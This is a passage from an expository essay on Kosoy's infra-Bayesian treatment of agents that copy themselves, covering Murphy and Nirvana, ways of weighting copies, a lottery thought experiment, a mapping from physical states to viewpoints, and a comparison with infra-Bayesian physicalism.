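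Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so the last rule gives him a reason to guess correctly. Murphy and Nirvana are a device for encoding, in a form an infra-Bayesian agent can use, the fact that the agent's observations depend on its own policy, and the agent never has to believe in either of them.

Suppose the robots toss the coin once and then choose between a and b once. A robot earns 0.9 if it remembers s₀ and 0.3 if it remembers s₁. If all robots take action a, their average reward is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7. If all take action b, it is 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.5. Suppose a robot plans to take action a. If Murphy guesses b, the robot is more likely to see s₁, but it will then take a, which Murphy didn't guess, and go to Nirvana. If the reward there is infinite, Murphy must avoid any such error, so he guesses a. The plan is then worth 0.7, and the robot correctly prefers it to b.

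Kosoy sets the reward in Nirvana at 1 instead, and Murphy may then gain from a partly wrong guess. He could guess that robots take b in s₀ and a in s₁, so that nobody makes a copy and each state has probability ½. Half the time, the robot sees s₀, contradicts the guess by taking a, and receives 1. The other half, it sees s₁, takes a as Murphy guessed, and receives 0.3. The robot therefore values its plan at the average, 0.65, which is less than the 0.7 that the population would really get, although it still makes the best choice here.

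Kosoy's claims concern robots that live for a very long time, so a single round doesn't refute them. She assumes that a typical robot can learn the hypothesis about Murphy, in which case the average utility of a late population is at least close to the best that any policy can guarantee under this hypothesis. She thinks this guaranteed value should equal the best average that any policy could actually achieve, but says that this still needs to be verified. One reason to want a proof is that it isn't obvious that repetition always makes partly wrong guesses a losing choice for Murphy.

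### Does each copy count as one?

So far we have counted each robot equally. We could instead divide a robot's weight equally among its successors, so that copying never increases the total weight. In the first example, s₁ would then be followed by s₀ or s₁ with probability ½ each at every step, and the golden ratio would not appear.

Kosoy expects her conclusions to hold for any fixed way of weighting the copies, although she hasn't proved this either. After a thousand steps, the robots have many different histories. If we count every robot equally, nearly all of them remember that about 62 percent of their visits to s₁ led to another s₁. If we instead divide the weight at every split, nearly all the weight belongs to robots that remember about 50 percent. Each robot learns from its own memories, so the first kind will expect 62 percent and the second kind 50 percent, and no robot has to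 decide which way of counting minds is correct. Kosoy compares these weightings to frames of reference and suggests that an agent can be rational in all of them at once.

This is an attractive answer to what a robot should believe, but we still have to choose weights when we ask which policy is best. Suppose 10,000 robots enter a lottery that each has a 1 percent chance of winning, and every winner turns itself into 99 robots. The 100 winners become 9,900, which equals the number of losers, so half the population now remembers winning. Copying has made the average robot far better off if we count every robot equally, but it has achieved nothing if we divide each winner's original weight among its copies, because the winners still have 1 percent of the total.

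Averaging over the remaining robots can also favor self-destruction. The transition rule allows a robot to have no successors, so if losing robots destroyed themselves, every remaining robot would remember winning, and the average would be as high as possible. Few people would accept that as a reason for losers to destroy themselves. The problem comes from the goal, not the probabilities. Kosoy's model uses what she calls "selfish" rewards, which means a policy is judged by the expected utility of one robot picked at random from a late population. The reader who raised the earlier objection mentioned adding up the rewards of all robots instead, and under that goal destroying a loser gains nothing. Kosoy calls the model a toy that isolates the main difficulty, and it would be unwise to use it to decide whether an agent should destroy itself.

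### From a physical state to viewpoints

The toy model contains a population of robots but no physics, and its robots never forget anything. Kosoy has outlined a fuller version that adds physics and lets agents forget. She starts with an "ontology chain", whose labels pair actions with observations, and replaces the observations with memory states to allow for agents that can't fully trust their memory.

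She then adds a second chain with a larger set S′ of physical states, and a mapping

p: S′ → ℕ^S.

The function p maps each physical state to the collection of viewpoints in that state. Each viewpoint is an element of S and describes the situation as one agent in that state would interpret it. The same element can occur more than once, because two agents may be in exactly the same situation.

Suppose the robots multiply as in the first example, and a physical state consists of three robots in a corridor, in states s₁, s₀ and s₁, and a clock that none of them can see. The mapping ignores the clock and the order of the robots and returns one s₀ and two s₁. For an empty corridor it returns an empty collection, so the model can represent a world with no agents as well as one with many copies.

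Kosoy requires the transition rules of the two chains to be compatible. She doesn't spell this out, but the natural reading is that two ways of calculating the next collection should agree. The first is to run physics for one step and then read off the viewpoints. In the corridor, the robot in s₀ becomes one in s₁, and each of the two robots in s₁ becomes one in each state, which gives two robots in s₀ and three in s₁. The second is to ignore the corridor and apply the transition rule directly to one s₀ and two s₁, which gives the same result. If the unseen clock affected how many copies a robot made, the second calculation would fail, and the viewpoints would have to include the clock's state.

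The requirement rules out many arbitrary mappings, such as one that counts robots correctly at even steps and returns nothing at odd steps. But it doesn't determine the mapping p. A mapping that always returns the empty collection passes, since no viewpoints lead to no viewpoints. A mapping that counts only the descendants of the leftmost robot also passes, if the physical state records which robots those are. Somebody still has to supply or learn the mapping, so p is a bridge rule for all agents at once. It is more flexible than the rule for a single camera because it allows for agents that appear, multiply and vanish, but it takes the idea of a viewpoint as given.

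Infra-Bayesian physicalism needs no such mapping to viewpoints, but it counts copies differently. Running the agent's program twice on the same history fixes the same output as running it once, so ninety-nine lottery winners with identical memories count as one until their experiences diverge. In the first example, a physicalist robot in s₁ would find that the world runs its program on two histories, one continuing with s₀ and the other with s₁. It would evaluate its policy by everything the world runs, without assigning a probability to becoming either successor.
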